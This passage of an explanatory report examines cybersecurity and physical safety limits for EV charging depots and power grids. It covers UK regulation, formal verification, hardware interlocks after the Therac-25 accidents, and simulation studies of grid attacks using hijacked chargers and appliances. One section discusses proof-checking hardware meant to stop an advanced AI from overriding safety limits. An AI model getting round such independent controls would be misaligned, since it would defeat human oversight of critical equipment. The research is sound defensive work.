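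CMS describes one proposed licence condition, a "load control check", in which the company would validate its data and signals to avoid unintended effects on devices or the wider system. Of all the British proposals, this comes closest to addressing mistakes by an authorised program, as well as intrusion. Its value would depend on whether the company checked the combined effect of thousands of signals as well as each signal separately.

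A British depot company with 200 megawatts of fast chargers would probably fall outside both regimes, because it would be below the NIS threshold and the licence covers household-scale devices, which do not include rapid chargers. DESNZ notes that regulators could still designate such a company individually. The government is also considering whether smaller operators of public chargers need their own rules.

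Firmware updates are also outside both regimes. A manufacturer might be able to rewrite the software in every charger it has sold, but it would not count as a load controller unless it sent load-control signals. Yet DESNZ lists tampered updates sent to large numbers of devices among the dangers. Regulators would have to reach the manufacturer indirectly, through load controllers' duty to manage their suppliers or a new power to designate critical suppliers. A company that only publishes electricity prices would also be exempt, even though cars following the same tariff can act together without any intruder.

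### Progress of the Bill and estimated costs

The Bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 24 November, the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments and rejected one of them by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. In October, the government had also tabled an amendment to help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI occur and prevent similar ones. Later regulations would set out the details (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

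Passing the Bill would not bring the load control rules into force immediately, because they also need secondary legislation. The June consultation dates this to around autumn 2027 in one place and 2028 at the earliest in another. Formal checks against the Tier 1 profile would begin in 2030. Until then, the case for regulation depends on expected benefits, because there will be no British results to judge it by.

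The government estimates the cost over ten years at £27 million to £64 million, with a central figure of £40 million. It assumes that 8 to 22 organisations would be covered in the first year, most likely 11. Those 11 would together spend an extra £2.0 million to £2.3 million a year on security, or about £200,000 each. These figures may be too low because they rely on a market analysis from 2023, and DESNZ has not estimated what companies would spend on building the staff and skills to reach the required outcomes.

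### European and American rules

The European Union regulates both the companies that run electricity systems and the manufacturers of connected products. Its network code on electricity cybersecurity, in force since 2024, can cover operators of charging points. Authorities use an index of how badly a cyberattack on a company could affect electricity flows between countries, rather than one fixed threshold in megawatts. High-impact companies must meet minimum controls, and critical-impact companies must meet advanced ones.

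The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills much of the gap that Britain's rules leave around firmware. It requires manufacturers of products with digital parts, including chargers, to fix security flaws for as long as they support the product. Manufacturers' first duties begin on 11 September 2026, when they must start reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). Most of the other requirements apply from December 2027, and chargers already on sale before then will largely be exempt from them unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

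In the United States, the national standards institute NIST published guidance specific to very fast charging in 2023. The report, NIST IR 8473, covers the vehicle, the charger, the operator's remote systems, and the building and utility networks. That scope matches the equipment in a robotaxi depot better than Britain's household-scale licence does. But the guidance is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own priorities.

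### Machine-checked proofs of software

Testing can find mistakes in a program but can rarely show that none are left. Formal verification tries to show this for particular properties. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do, and constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

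Until recently, most software was too expensive to prove correct. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. The newest argument for securing software is that AI can write the proof, which is the hardest and slowest part of the work, and so make verification much cheaper.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why language models suit this work despite their errors. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model must try again, so nobody needs to trust the model's judgement. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal-methods company Galois, argues that security may then no longer depend on a race to fix the next flaw. Galois sells this kind of work, but it cites real progress in mathematics, where AI systems have translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into a form that a proof checker can verify.

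Some charging software is a good candidate for formal proof. Engineers could try to prove that the charger code that reads incoming messages never writes outside its allotted memory, which would remove a common route for intruders. They could also prove that a charger never installs an update without checking its signature, or that a depot's load management never allocates more power than the site's limit. The guarantee on load management would protect against an agent's mistakes as well as intruders, provided that the agent could not bypass the load management.

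Program size still limits what can be formally verified. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and protecting larger ones with other defences that scale more easily. A proof may also cover only part of a program, or only some of the inputs it receives in ordinary use. For example, it might show that no input up to a set size can crash a charger's message-reading code with a memory error, but not cover longer inputs.

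A proof also covers only what its specification states. A proof that a charger never exceeds its own current limit does not rule out 5,000 chargers starting together, because the specification does not cover their total current. A proof that a charger obeys only authenticated commands does not protect against an intruder with a stolen key or an agent with a bad plan, since both can send authenticated commands. Proofs about software assume that the equipment behaves as described. A contactor whose contacts have welded together will keep passing current after a correct program signals it to open, and a broken sensor can lead the same program to the wrong decision.

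Finally, the proof applies only to the program that engineers verified, and anyone who can replace the firmware can install a different one. Signature checks make that harder for outsiders, but the manufacturer still needs a way to issue updates, and an intruder who gains control of the signing process can issue them too.

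## The view that limits must be physical and independent of software

A fuse has no firmware, so nobody can reprogram it. Supporters of physical limits argue that any safeguard whose failure could kill someone or destroy equipment should also work without software, so that it holds even if the agents' software is entirely wrong or was written by an intruder.

Supporters of this view have no objection to secure software. Below the physical limit, operators can let software divide the power, schedule the cars and respond to prices. The limit matters only once the software has failed, and, like the grid's own protections, it works the same way whatever caused the failure.

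The argument also depends on how fuses and software fail. A fuse can fail in only a few ways, which engineers can test for, while a program can do anything its hardware is capable of, and testers will never try most of it. The fuses in a thousand chargers also usually fail at different times, unlike a thousand copies of one program. A bad batch could give many fuses the same defect, but nobody can introduce that defect over a network after installation.

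### The Therac-25 accidents

The classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal target, so the target had to be in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, also offered both treatments. AECL and a French partner had based it on a machine that worked without a computer, and they kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL gave the software more responsibility for safety and chose not to duplicate all of the hardware protection. In its 1983 safety analysis,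 AECL left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software registered corrections only early in that time. As a result, one part of the machine changed to electrons while another remained set for X-rays. The patient was due to receive 180 rads and got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The radiation overwhelmed the sensors, so the console showed too low a dose. When the machine stopped, the operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later, and the same error killed a second patient at the clinic.

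The Therac-20 contained this error too. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on the centre's Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. Their edits triggered the same error as in Tyler, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the two machines shared a bug and only the one without independent circuits injured anyone.

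In January 1987, while AECL and the regulators were still working out the repairs, an unrelated software error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. The American regulator, the FDA, concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety. AECL's final repairs included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, and hardware that kept the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong position. A clinic in Vancouver had earlier added its own interlock, which AECL had called redundant.

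Leveson and Turner conclude that "there will always be another bug" and advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also warn against blaming the software alone, because AECL had investigated early reports poorly, documented little and trusted its own risk figures. Interlocks would not have corrected these failures, but they would probably have prevented most of the injuries.

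In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) finds that engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the interlocks that remain. Leveson adds that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors like those in the Therac-25. This weakens the case that formal verification will make physical limits unnecessary, since a proof that software meets its requirements does not show that the requirements are right.

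### How physical limits work

A fully independent limit has its own sensor and does not need power from the system it protects. It has no network connection, and nobody can change its settings remotely.

A fuse meets all these conditions with one strip of metal. The current passes through the strip, and too much current melts it. The circuit then stays broken until someone fits a new fuse.

A breaker does the same job but can be reset. In a simple breaker, a mild overload warms a strip made of two metals, which bends and releases a spring that opens the contacts. In a short circuit, an electromagnet releases the spring almost at once. Large breakers, such as the main breaker of a depot, usually have an electronic unit that measures the current and triggers the trip. Some of these units have a network port and settings that staff can change remotely. A main breaker is therefore independent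 only if the depot's builders choose one without those features or disable them.

A thermal cut-off opens the circuit at a fixed temperature, when a metal disc inside it snaps into a different shape or a pellet melts. It protects against loose connections, which can become dangerously hot while carrying a normal current that won't trip a fuse or breaker.

A hard-wired current limit caps the current without switching it off. In a fast charger, a small circuit with fixed components can compare the converter's output with a fixed reference and keep the output from exceeding it, whatever the charger's computer requests. Buying a smaller converter is a cruder way to get the same result.

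Emergency stops and interlock loops both cut power through a contactor, a switch that stays closed only while a small current flows through its coil. When that current stops, a spring opens the contactor. An interlock loop routes the coil's current through a chain of switches, for example on a cabinet door, the gate of a robot's charging bay and the emergency stop button. Opening any of these switches cuts the power. A broken wire or a dead power supply has the same effect, so the loop's most likely failures lead to the safe state. The emergency stop button also locks in place when pressed, and the power stays off until a person releases it by hand.

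Interlocks can also protect against mechanical damage. Under the 2008 American electrical code, reproduced in Solar365's *625-Electric Vehicle Charging System*, most chargers had to cut the power automatically if strain on the cable could tear it and expose live parts. The exceptions were small portable units that plug into ordinary outlets.

The same parts can make an interlock that works independently of software or one that relies on it. If the switches only send a signal to the charger's computer, which then opens the contactor, a software error can leave the power on. Physical devices can also fail. A welded contactor stays closed when its coil loses current, so designers put a fuse or breaker in the same circuit.

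### A depot with more chargers than power

Suppose a depot has 50 chargers of 120 kilowatts each, 6 megawatts in total, but a grid connection of 3 megawatts. The main breaker, the cables and the transformer are also rated for 3 megawatts. Load management limits the site to 2.7 megawatts. If 22 cars are charging, each can draw the full 120 kilowatts. If all 50 are charging, they average 54 kilowatts each.

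The table shows what the main breaker would do in normal operation and in three kinds of software failure.

| Software behaviour | Site load | Main breaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load management works | 2.7 MW | Stays closed | Cars charge normally |
| The limit is slightly too high | 3.1 MW | May stay closed for hours | Equipment runs hotter than intended |
| Every charger runs at full power | 6 MW | Opens, probably within minutes | The whole site loses power |
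| The total is correct, but one battery gets too much | 2.7 MW | Stays closed | Only protection in the charger or vehicle can stop it |

At 6 megawatts the current is double what the cables can carry continuously. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the cables produce four times as much heat as at 3 megawatts. They take time to warm up, and a correctly chosen breaker opens before the heat damages their insulation. The depot loses power and its cars stop charging, but nothing catches fire. Staff then have to disconnect some chargers or repair the software before restoring power, because otherwise the breaker will trip again.

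The smaller overload, at 3.1 megawatts, is harder to catch because the cables produce only about 7 per cent more heat than at their rated load. Breakers tolerate small overloads to avoid tripping needlessly, so the equipment needs enough margin to survive them.

A main breaker cannot protect a single battery, because one charger accounts for only 4 per cent of the connection's capacity. The charger or the vehicle has to provide that protection, and fire tests on chargers show how well it works.

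The depot's builders could reduce the consequences of a software failure by dividing the chargers into five groups of ten, each with a 0.6-megawatt breaker. If the software for one group failed, those ten chargers could start to draw 1.2 megawatts, but their breaker would open and the other 40 chargers would keep working. If all five groups ran the same faulty program, all five breakers might open, but the site still could not draw more than about 3 megawatts for long.

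A hard-wired limit of 60 kilowatts on each charger would go further. The 50 chargers together could then draw at most 3 megawatts, so a software failure could not overload the connection and no breaker would need to trip. But a car alone in the depot would charge at half the speed.

### Load management in electrical codes

Designers normally size a building's supply by adding up the ratings of the equipment it will feed, but American rules make an exception for managed charging. Under the 2023 National Electrical Code, as quoted in Leviton's *625.40, 625.42(A)(B), 625.43 Electric Vehicle Branch Circuit*, the load on the supply is taken to be the maximum that the energy management system permits. The invented depot could therefore have a 3-megawatt supply instead of a 6-megawatt one. A companion clause, in Leviton's *220.70 Energy Management Systems (EMS)*, lets designers use the system's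 maximum current setting in their calculations.

The savings can be large. Facilitiesnet gives the example of a parking garage whose chargers total 1,660 kilowatts, four times its 415-kilowatt supply. It says many engineers will probably hesitate over this and notes that the code places most of the responsibility on the load management technology. A table in the Washington State Building Code Council's *Load Management System Examples* (2021) allows up to 17 chargers on a 150-ampere breaker, which leaves less than 9 amperes for each when all are in use.

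Designers were sharing capacity in this way long before electric cars were common. Ode (2026), in *The 411 on EMS and PCS*, recalls using energy management in the early 1980s to install smaller supplies. But a user could press a bypass button, run everything at once and overload the system. The 2014 code added a separate article on energy management systems.

The 2026 code adds a safety margin for power control systems, which limit the current on a circuit to prevent overloads. When designers rely on such a system to size a supply, a qualified person must set its limit at no more than 80 per cent of the rating of the breaker or fuse. With a 3-megawatt breaker, the invented depot could draw only 2.4 megawatts. To keep its 2.7 megawatts, it would need a breaker rated at about 3.4 megawatts. If the builders installed that breaker but kept the 3-megawatt transformer, a load of 3.3 megawatts would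 overheat the transformer without tripping the breaker.

The new rules also forbid an energy management system to let a circuit or supply become overloaded, according to Electrical Contractor's *Load control calculations for monitored and nonmonitored loads*. Such a rule cannot guarantee that the software will comply. Code Book City, a training site, advises designers to do the "sorting out" themselves and not to use energy management "to add phantom capacity". This advice is hard to reconcile with the exception for chargers, which exists so that more of them can share a supply.

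Supporters of physical limits accept managed charging as long as the breaker matches the weakest equipment it protects, so that a software failure causes a blackout at the depot instead of a fire. They object if load management is the only protection for a cable or transformer.

The code also lets an installer turn down a charger's maximum current and count the charger at the lower figure, if access to the adjustment is restricted. Whether this is a physical limit depends on the type of adjustment. An intruder on the network cannot turn a dial under a sealed cover, but might be able to change a setting protected only by a password.

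### Cyber-Informed Engineering

Builders cannot put an independent limit on every one of a depot's thousands of parts. Cyber-Informed Engineering is a method for deciding where such limits matter most. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories developed it, with Idaho National Laboratory in a leading role, and the department published a national strategy for it in 2022.

*Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) describes a design process that starts with the functions whose failure would be most catastrophic. The design team asks how digital equipment could cause that failure, then changes the design to make it impossible or less harmful. Ordinary security work tends to come at the end of a project, when fewer changes are possible. Idaho National Laboratory also has a related method for working through how an attacker would approach sabotage, described in *Consequence-driven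 Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021). The laboratory applies this method with companies whose services are critical to national security.

Wright and Sachs use a ranking from workplace safety to choose among remedies. The worst consequence at a depot might be a battery fire that spreads along a row of parked cars.

- **Elimination** removes the possibility altogether. The depot could buy chargers that are physically unable to deliver more power than the fleet's batteries can safely take.
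- **Substitution** replaces the hazard with a smaller one, such as a battery chemistry that is less prone to thermal runaway. The team then has to check the replacement for new problems.
- **Engineered controls** stop a digital failure from causing the harm. A thermal cut-off is one example. Wright and Sachs require the team to make sure that the control does not itself depend on a digital mechanism.
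- **Administrative measures** are rules for staff, such as regular inspections. They are cheap but less effective.
- **Protective barriers** reduce the damage without preventing the failure. At a depot these could be fire walls or wider gaps between bays.

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) turns the approach into four steps. A team defines what the system is for, lists its data and the order of its operations, works out what manipulation at each stage could cause, and chooses remedies. In one example, a sensor reports a battery's temperature to a management computer. The computer compares the reading with a stored maximum and, if the battery is too hot, signals a contactor to disconnect it.

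A cut-off that opens a contactor when the battery exceeds a stored maximum temperature still depends on software, because software makes the comparison. If the stored maximum is too high, the battery can stay connected as it overheats. A separate thermal switch in the contactor's coil circuit would disconnect the battery at a fixed temperature, whatever maximum the computer had stored.

Designers can also make equipment strong enough to withstand the worst command the software could send. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, advise engineers to consider three things together: the quantity that could become dangerous, the device that changes it, and the strength of whatever contains it. At a depot, a cable thick enough to carry the charger's full output doesn't need software to protect it from that output.

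Some Cyber-Informed Engineering controls do not meet the stricter standard of independence from software. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* describes engineered controls as non-digital methods that protect the physical process, in contrast to firewalls and encryption, which protect data and networks. But a database described in Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* includes controls that work at the "physical and algorithmic levels", and an algorithm is software that an intruder could replace. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* also presents the method as an addition to existing cybersecurity standards, so it supports the case for securing software as well.

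The laboratory has also applied this thinking to fast chargers. *Consequence-Driven Cybersecurity for High-Power Electric Vehicle* (2023) argues for building in protection while the technology is new, because later additions cost more and work less well. The laboratory's Cerberus system uses basic sensors and computer hardware to detect tampering with a charger and limit the damage (Hall, 2024, *Cerberus*). It is separate from the charger's own computer, so it can help when an intruder controls that computer. However, Cerberus is also a computer and could have errors of its own. A fuse behind it would protect against some of them.

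There is little evidence yet of how much harm the method prevents. Wright and Sachs report that designers of advanced nuclear reactors and consultants in the water industry have used it, but they give no figures for accidents or attacks avoided. Its place in official standards is also still unsettled. In May 2026, *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026) presented ways to fill a gap in NIST's families of security controls.

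### Hardware that checks proofs

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) also proposes using hardware to block dangerous actions by advanced AI. Secure hardware in robots, drones and critical infrastructure would check a proof that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing the machine to carry it out. The AI could write the proof but would not control the hardware that checks it. In principle, a charger built this way would not raise its power without a valid proof that the increase was safe.

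As with a physical limit, the AI cannot overrule this check. Unlike a fuse, however, the checker is itself a computer and needs a correct specification, accurate sensors and a mathematical model that matches the real equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of hardware and provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems. They mention fuses only as parts that could disable a device if someone tampered with it, and they acknowledge that an attacker might trigger the fuses deliberately to put the equipment out of service.

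For a cable or a battery, a fuse or thermal cut-off is simpler than proof-checking hardware and already available. Proof-checking hardware might be more useful for limits that no local device can measure, such as the total power a fleet draws across a country. But to enforce a national total, it would need up-to-date power readings from every depot, and therefore a network connection, which a fuse does not need.

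## Whether coordinated charging can destabilise a power grid

How much a national limit on charging matters depends on how a grid responds when thousands of chargers change their power together. Nobody can test this on a working grid, so the evidence comes from computer simulations, which researchers have disagreed about since 2018.

The simulations all model a grid as nodes joined by lines. Each node stands for a substation with its attached customers or power stations. The researchers assume that an intruder already controls some of the load, then change that load suddenly and calculate the consequences. They don't estimate how likely such a takeover is.

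The grid can fail in three ways: its frequency can leave the safe range, overloaded lines can set off a cascade of failures, or the voltage in one area can collapse because the local load has become too heavy for the grid to supply.

### Blackouts on a model with few protections

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) considered internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances rather than car chargers. The hypothetical attacker had hijacked many of these devices and did not need to know how the grid operated.

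On a small model of the western American grid, a sudden and very large rise in demand, of 30 per cent, caused every generator to disconnect. More worryingly, a far smaller rise overloaded lines in a model of a European national grid as it stood in 2008, starting a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86 per cent of demand lost its supply. On a model of the same grid in 2004, the same rise cut off none of the demand, and a rise ten times as large cut off 46 per cent. The researchers suggest that the lines in the 2008 model may already have been closer to their limits.

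An attack could also raise costs without causing a blackout. In the worst case Soltan and colleagues simulated, generating power cost about a fifth more because the operator had to use more expensive reserve power stations.

The study acknowledges that it used public data, which may not match real grids, and did not fully model the controls that limit the damage after a first failure, such as load shedding. Its cascades may therefore show only the worst case. It also notes that an attacker must hijack devices that are all inside one grid's territory, which is harder than collecting devices for an ordinary attack on a website. This obstacle may be smaller for charging, since a charging operator's central system already commands many chargers in the same country.

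In 2019 an expert at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought attacks that use coordinated charging to destabilise the grid were unlikely, but would become more plausible as more high-power equipment went online, according to Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government.

### Adding the protections

Huang and colleagues replied a year later, using a much larger model of a North American regional grid, with more than 5,000 nodes, and a program that tracked cascading failures in detail. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled a portion of demand, and they included the grid's automatic protections in the simulation.

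Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza Domingo and colleagues (2023) summarise the results, which were far milder, in *Confronting the Threat*. A widespread blackout was extremely hard to cause with devices spread evenly over the grid. Even when the grid started in a weakened state, the blackout was only partial. Load shedding cut off some customers, and other relays disconnected some generators when the frequency rose too high. The grid then quickly stabilised.

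Huang and colleagues also suggested that the European model in *BlackIoT* might not have met the N-1 rule. If so, losing a single line could have started a cascade without any intruder, and the simulation would have exaggerated what an intruder could do to a properly run grid. This is a serious objection to the 86 per cent figure, but it doesn't affect the more general point that grids with less spare line capacity are easier to disrupt.

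Later work also indicates that damaging cases are uncommon. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) searches for them with a statistical method designed for rare events, because ordinary random trials on a grid that follows the N-1 rule would rarely produce one.

### A better-informed intruder

In *MaDIoT 2.0* (short for "manipulation of demand via the Internet of Things"), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) accepted that existing protections had stopped the earlier simulated attacks, but argued that this depended on the intruder knowing little. They assumed an intruder with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state, and concluded that this made more sophisticated attacks possible. Cardenas had also worked on the reassuring 2019 study.

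The reported success rates on a 39-node model of the New England grid were between 67 and 91 per cent. But Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues could not tell what the paper counted as a success, and they doubt that many intruders would have the necessary knowledge and resources. In a later paper they call the assumption that an attacker has this knowledge a "strong hypothesis", because grid operators usually protect such information well. This is a reason to think the attack is less likely, but it doesn't show that the attack would fail if an intruder obtained the information, for example by breaking into the grid operator's systems.

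### The same attack on two grids

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by simulating similar attacks on the New England model, with about 6,100 megawatts of demand, and a simplified 66-node European grid, with about 15,600 megawatts. They assumed an intruder without advanced knowledge and chose the affected nodes at random, although other conditions were close to a worst case. They modelled load shedding, generators that disconnect at high frequency, and relays that disconnect customers when the voltage is too high or too low.

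An attack counted as successful if any protection equipment disconnected any customer or generator. Up to 100 per cent of attacks succeeded on the New England model and about 30 per cent on the European one, partly because the New England grid is smaller, so the same number of devices made up about two and a half times as large a share of its demand.

Attacks succeeded less often on the European model than on the New England model, but did more damage when they worked. In a bad case on the New England model, load shedding removed about as much demand as the intruder had added, and the grid stayed stable. In a bad case on the European model, the voltage collapsed in one area and generators lost synchronism with the rest of the grid. Demand ended about 20 per cent lower than before the attack, a loss much larger than the load the intruder had switched on.

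Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues (2025), in *MaDIoT 3.0*, then added solar panels to one area of the European model, enough to meet 10 per cent of its demand. Attacks succeeded less often and did less harm, mainly because the panels raised the local voltage beforehand. Bell was concerned that solar panels weaken load shedding in Britain, so they may make an emergency less likely but also weaken the last defence against it. When the simulated intruder both raised demand and switched off solar panels, the extra demand affected the outcome more.

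All this work has two omissions, both noted in the 2023 paper. The models leave out how local distribution networks and their protections behave, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. They also leave out control-room staff, who could change the output of power stations before an overload spread. This second omission probably makes the results too pessimistic.

### Simulations of Britain and Sweden

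Most earlier studies used invented test grids, which are of limited use to a regulator setting a threshold for a real grid. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) instead used a model that NESO publishes, which divides Britain into 36 zones with a total demand of about 40,000 megawatts. The model is based on a NESO planning document from 2013.

The published model contains no batteries, so the researchers added some. With 500 megawatts of fast batteries, the grid could absorb a sudden rise in demand 50 per cent larger before load shedding began. Batteries that delivered full power when the frequency was 0.2 hertz from normal raised the load needed to push it below 49.8 hertz by 56 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for batteries that reached full power only at 0.5 hertz. Adding capacity brought smaller gains. With a mixture of the two types of battery,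 going from 400 to 600 megawatts increased the rise in demand the grid could absorb before load shedding by 14 per cent.

In every simulated case, it took well over 300 megawatts, Britain's planned threshold, to push the grid's frequency out of its normal range. But the simulations covered only one level of demand, and DESNZ chose the threshold for a grid already in difficulty.

In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025) examine whether Sweden already has enough remotely controlled equipment to threaten its power grid. They estimate 1,747 megawatts of flexible capacity for 2025, including batteries, heat pumps and chargers, and expect 8,000 by 2030. They conclude that an attack would take a large amount of power, but that the present capacity "could potentially be sufficient to disrupt the grid on a national level".

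"Disrupt" here means only that the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz. Sweden's grid has dropped below that level and recovered without using its last automatic defence, which starts at 48.8 hertz. An intruder would also need about four-fifths of the country's flexible capacity, which many separate companies control. Under the assumptions that an intruder misused only the large batteries and that the reserves responded fully and at once, the frequency stayed within its normal range.

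The model was small, with nine nodes and three generators scaled to represent Sweden. When tested against three real disturbances, it reproduced the lowest frequency fairly well but recovered in about 12 seconds, whereas the real grid took about 30. Charging also accounts for only 500 of the 8,000 megawatts forecast for Sweden in 2030, while equipment for making hydrogen accounts for more than half.

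### Overloaded lines in Germany

*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* measures how many lines an intruder could overload while the grid's frequency stays stable, and tests how much segmentation would prevent these overloads.

The researchers combined Germany's official register of public chargers with a reconstruction of the country's transmission grid that has 585 nodes and 948 branches (lines and transformers). The register lists 11,201 operators, whose chargers total 6,600 megawatts. The 20 largest operators have 58 per cent of that capacity, and the model allows an intruder to break into only those 20. It also caps the total change in load at 600 megawatts, roughly Germany's automatic reserve, so the frequency stays under control and any harm comes from overloads.

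The study covered four combinations of demand, wind and sunshine. Without segmentation, compromising two operators could overload two to four branches, depending on conditions, and compromising ten could overload six to twelve. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one branch, so even the lowest result, two overloaded branches, exceeds that margin.

#### Finding the fewest divisions

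The researchers designed the defence as a contest between a defender and an intruder. The defender divides each operator's chargers into as few segments as possible. The intruder then takes over a fixed number of segments and tries to overload as many branches as possible. A program finds the worst attack, changes the segments to block it, and repeats this until no attack can overload more than one branch.

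On a test grid with 24 nodes and five operators, an exact version of this method needed six segments, so only one operator had to divide its system. The German grid was too large for the exact method in all but one case. For the hardest conditions, with ten segments compromised, the researchers used a shortcut that repeatedly split each compromised segment in two. This produced the "optimised" plan, which needed 70 segments, though a better plan may exist.

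The study compared the optimised plan with a simple rule that no segment may control more than 50 megawatts of chargers. Each operator divides its capacity evenly, and nobody needs a model of the grid. The rule required 86 segments, 23 per cent more than the optimised plan's 70. Excluding the 20 systems that the operators already had, the rule required 66 new segments and the plan 50, a difference of 32 per cent. That still seems a modest increase for a rule that companies could follow and inspectors could check.

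With a looser limit of 100 megawatts, two branches could still overload in some conditions. Grouping nearby chargers into the same segment also worked badly. One such plan used 113 segments and still missed its target.

#### How far to trust the result

Several assumptions make the threat look larger than it is today. In the model, 70 per cent of charging capacity is in use at any moment, every idle charger has a car ready to charge, and every charging car can send power back to the grid. These high values are meant to represent a busier network and newer cars. The intruder in the model also has perfect knowledge.

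The simulation counts overloads but doesn't show that any customer would lose power. The researchers had no data on how much current each line can carry for a short time, so they allowed 5 per cent above the permanent rating. Some real lines can carry more than that for long enough for staff to correct the overload.

Other assumptions make the threat look smaller. The register covers only public chargers, so it omits home chargers and private depots like those robotaxi fleets use. The defence also assumes that the segments share no flaws, yet the researchers justify the case of ten compromised operators by noting that many operators may buy systems from the same few suppliers. Separately developed software would cost far more than separate networks, and the study counts segments but does not estimate their cost.

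### The cost of running a grid with margin

The grid operator can also prepare by keeping more spare capacity on its lines. Soltan, Mittal and Poor worked out what this would cost in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), and published the final version in 2020 as *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*.

The methods search for the cheapest way to run the power stations so that no line overloads after a sudden change in demand of up to a chosen size. If normal demand at node *i* is *pᵢ*, the intruder can move it anywhere between (1 − α)*pᵢ* and (1 + α)*pᵢ*. An α of 0.08 means the intruder can raise or lower demand at every node by up to 8 per cent.

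Checking every extreme case on a test grid with 57 nodes would have meant solving about 4 trillion separate problems, so the researchers developed two shortcuts: a fast one that solves a single problem and a slower one that improves its answer in steps. The table shows the extra running cost of the New England model.

| Demand change to withstand | Extra cost, fast method | Extra cost, slower method |
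|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution found | 5.3% |

The cost is small at first, then rises steeply as the lines run out of spare capacity. At 8 per cent, the slower method adds $1,130 an hour, or about $10 million a year if conditions stayed the same. Britain's planned security rules would cost businesses about £4 million a year on a grid more than six times as large. The comparison is rough because the rules make a takeover less likely, while the margin limits the overloads after one.

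Costs also vary greatly between grids. A 30-node test grid could withstand a 22 per cent change at no extra cost, and a 28 per cent change at an extra cost of less than 1 per cent. An operator would have to repeat the calculation for its own network to decide whether the margin was worth the cost.

It is cheaper to check only that staff could clear a brief overload, because the grid runs as usual. On the New England model, this works for changes of up to 9.6 per cent. Both approaches assume that the grid's frequency stays stable, so the operator still has to pay for reserves.

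### What the researchers disagree about

Much of the dispute is because the teams asked different questions. The table compares what each team assumed the intruder knew and what it counted as harm.

| Study | Intruder's knowledge of the grid | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, *BlackIoT* | Little | Generators, lines or customers lost |
| Huang and colleagues | Little | Cascades and frequency disturbances |
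| Shekari and colleagues | Extensive | Widespread blackout |
| Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, 2023 | Little | Any customer or generator disconnected |
| Myrén and colleagues | Can watch the frequency | Frequency outside set limits |
| *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* | Complete | More than one overloaded branch |

A grid can have several overloaded lines, as in the German study, and still avoid a widespread blackout, as in the North American one, so the two results are compatible. Whether overloaded lines lead to a widespread blackout depends on how quickly staff relieve them, which neither study establishes.

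Simulations that include grid protections usually produce a partial blackout or none at all, so the total collapses in the 2018 simulations look like artifacts of the model. These results assume that load shedding works as designed.

Researchers disagree more about what an intruder would know. The German team assumed perfect knowledge because a defence that holds against the best-informed intruder also holds against all the others. That assumption is reasonable for designing a defence, but it is little help in estimating how likely the attack is. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues make the opposite assumption to study the attacks a grid is more likely to face.

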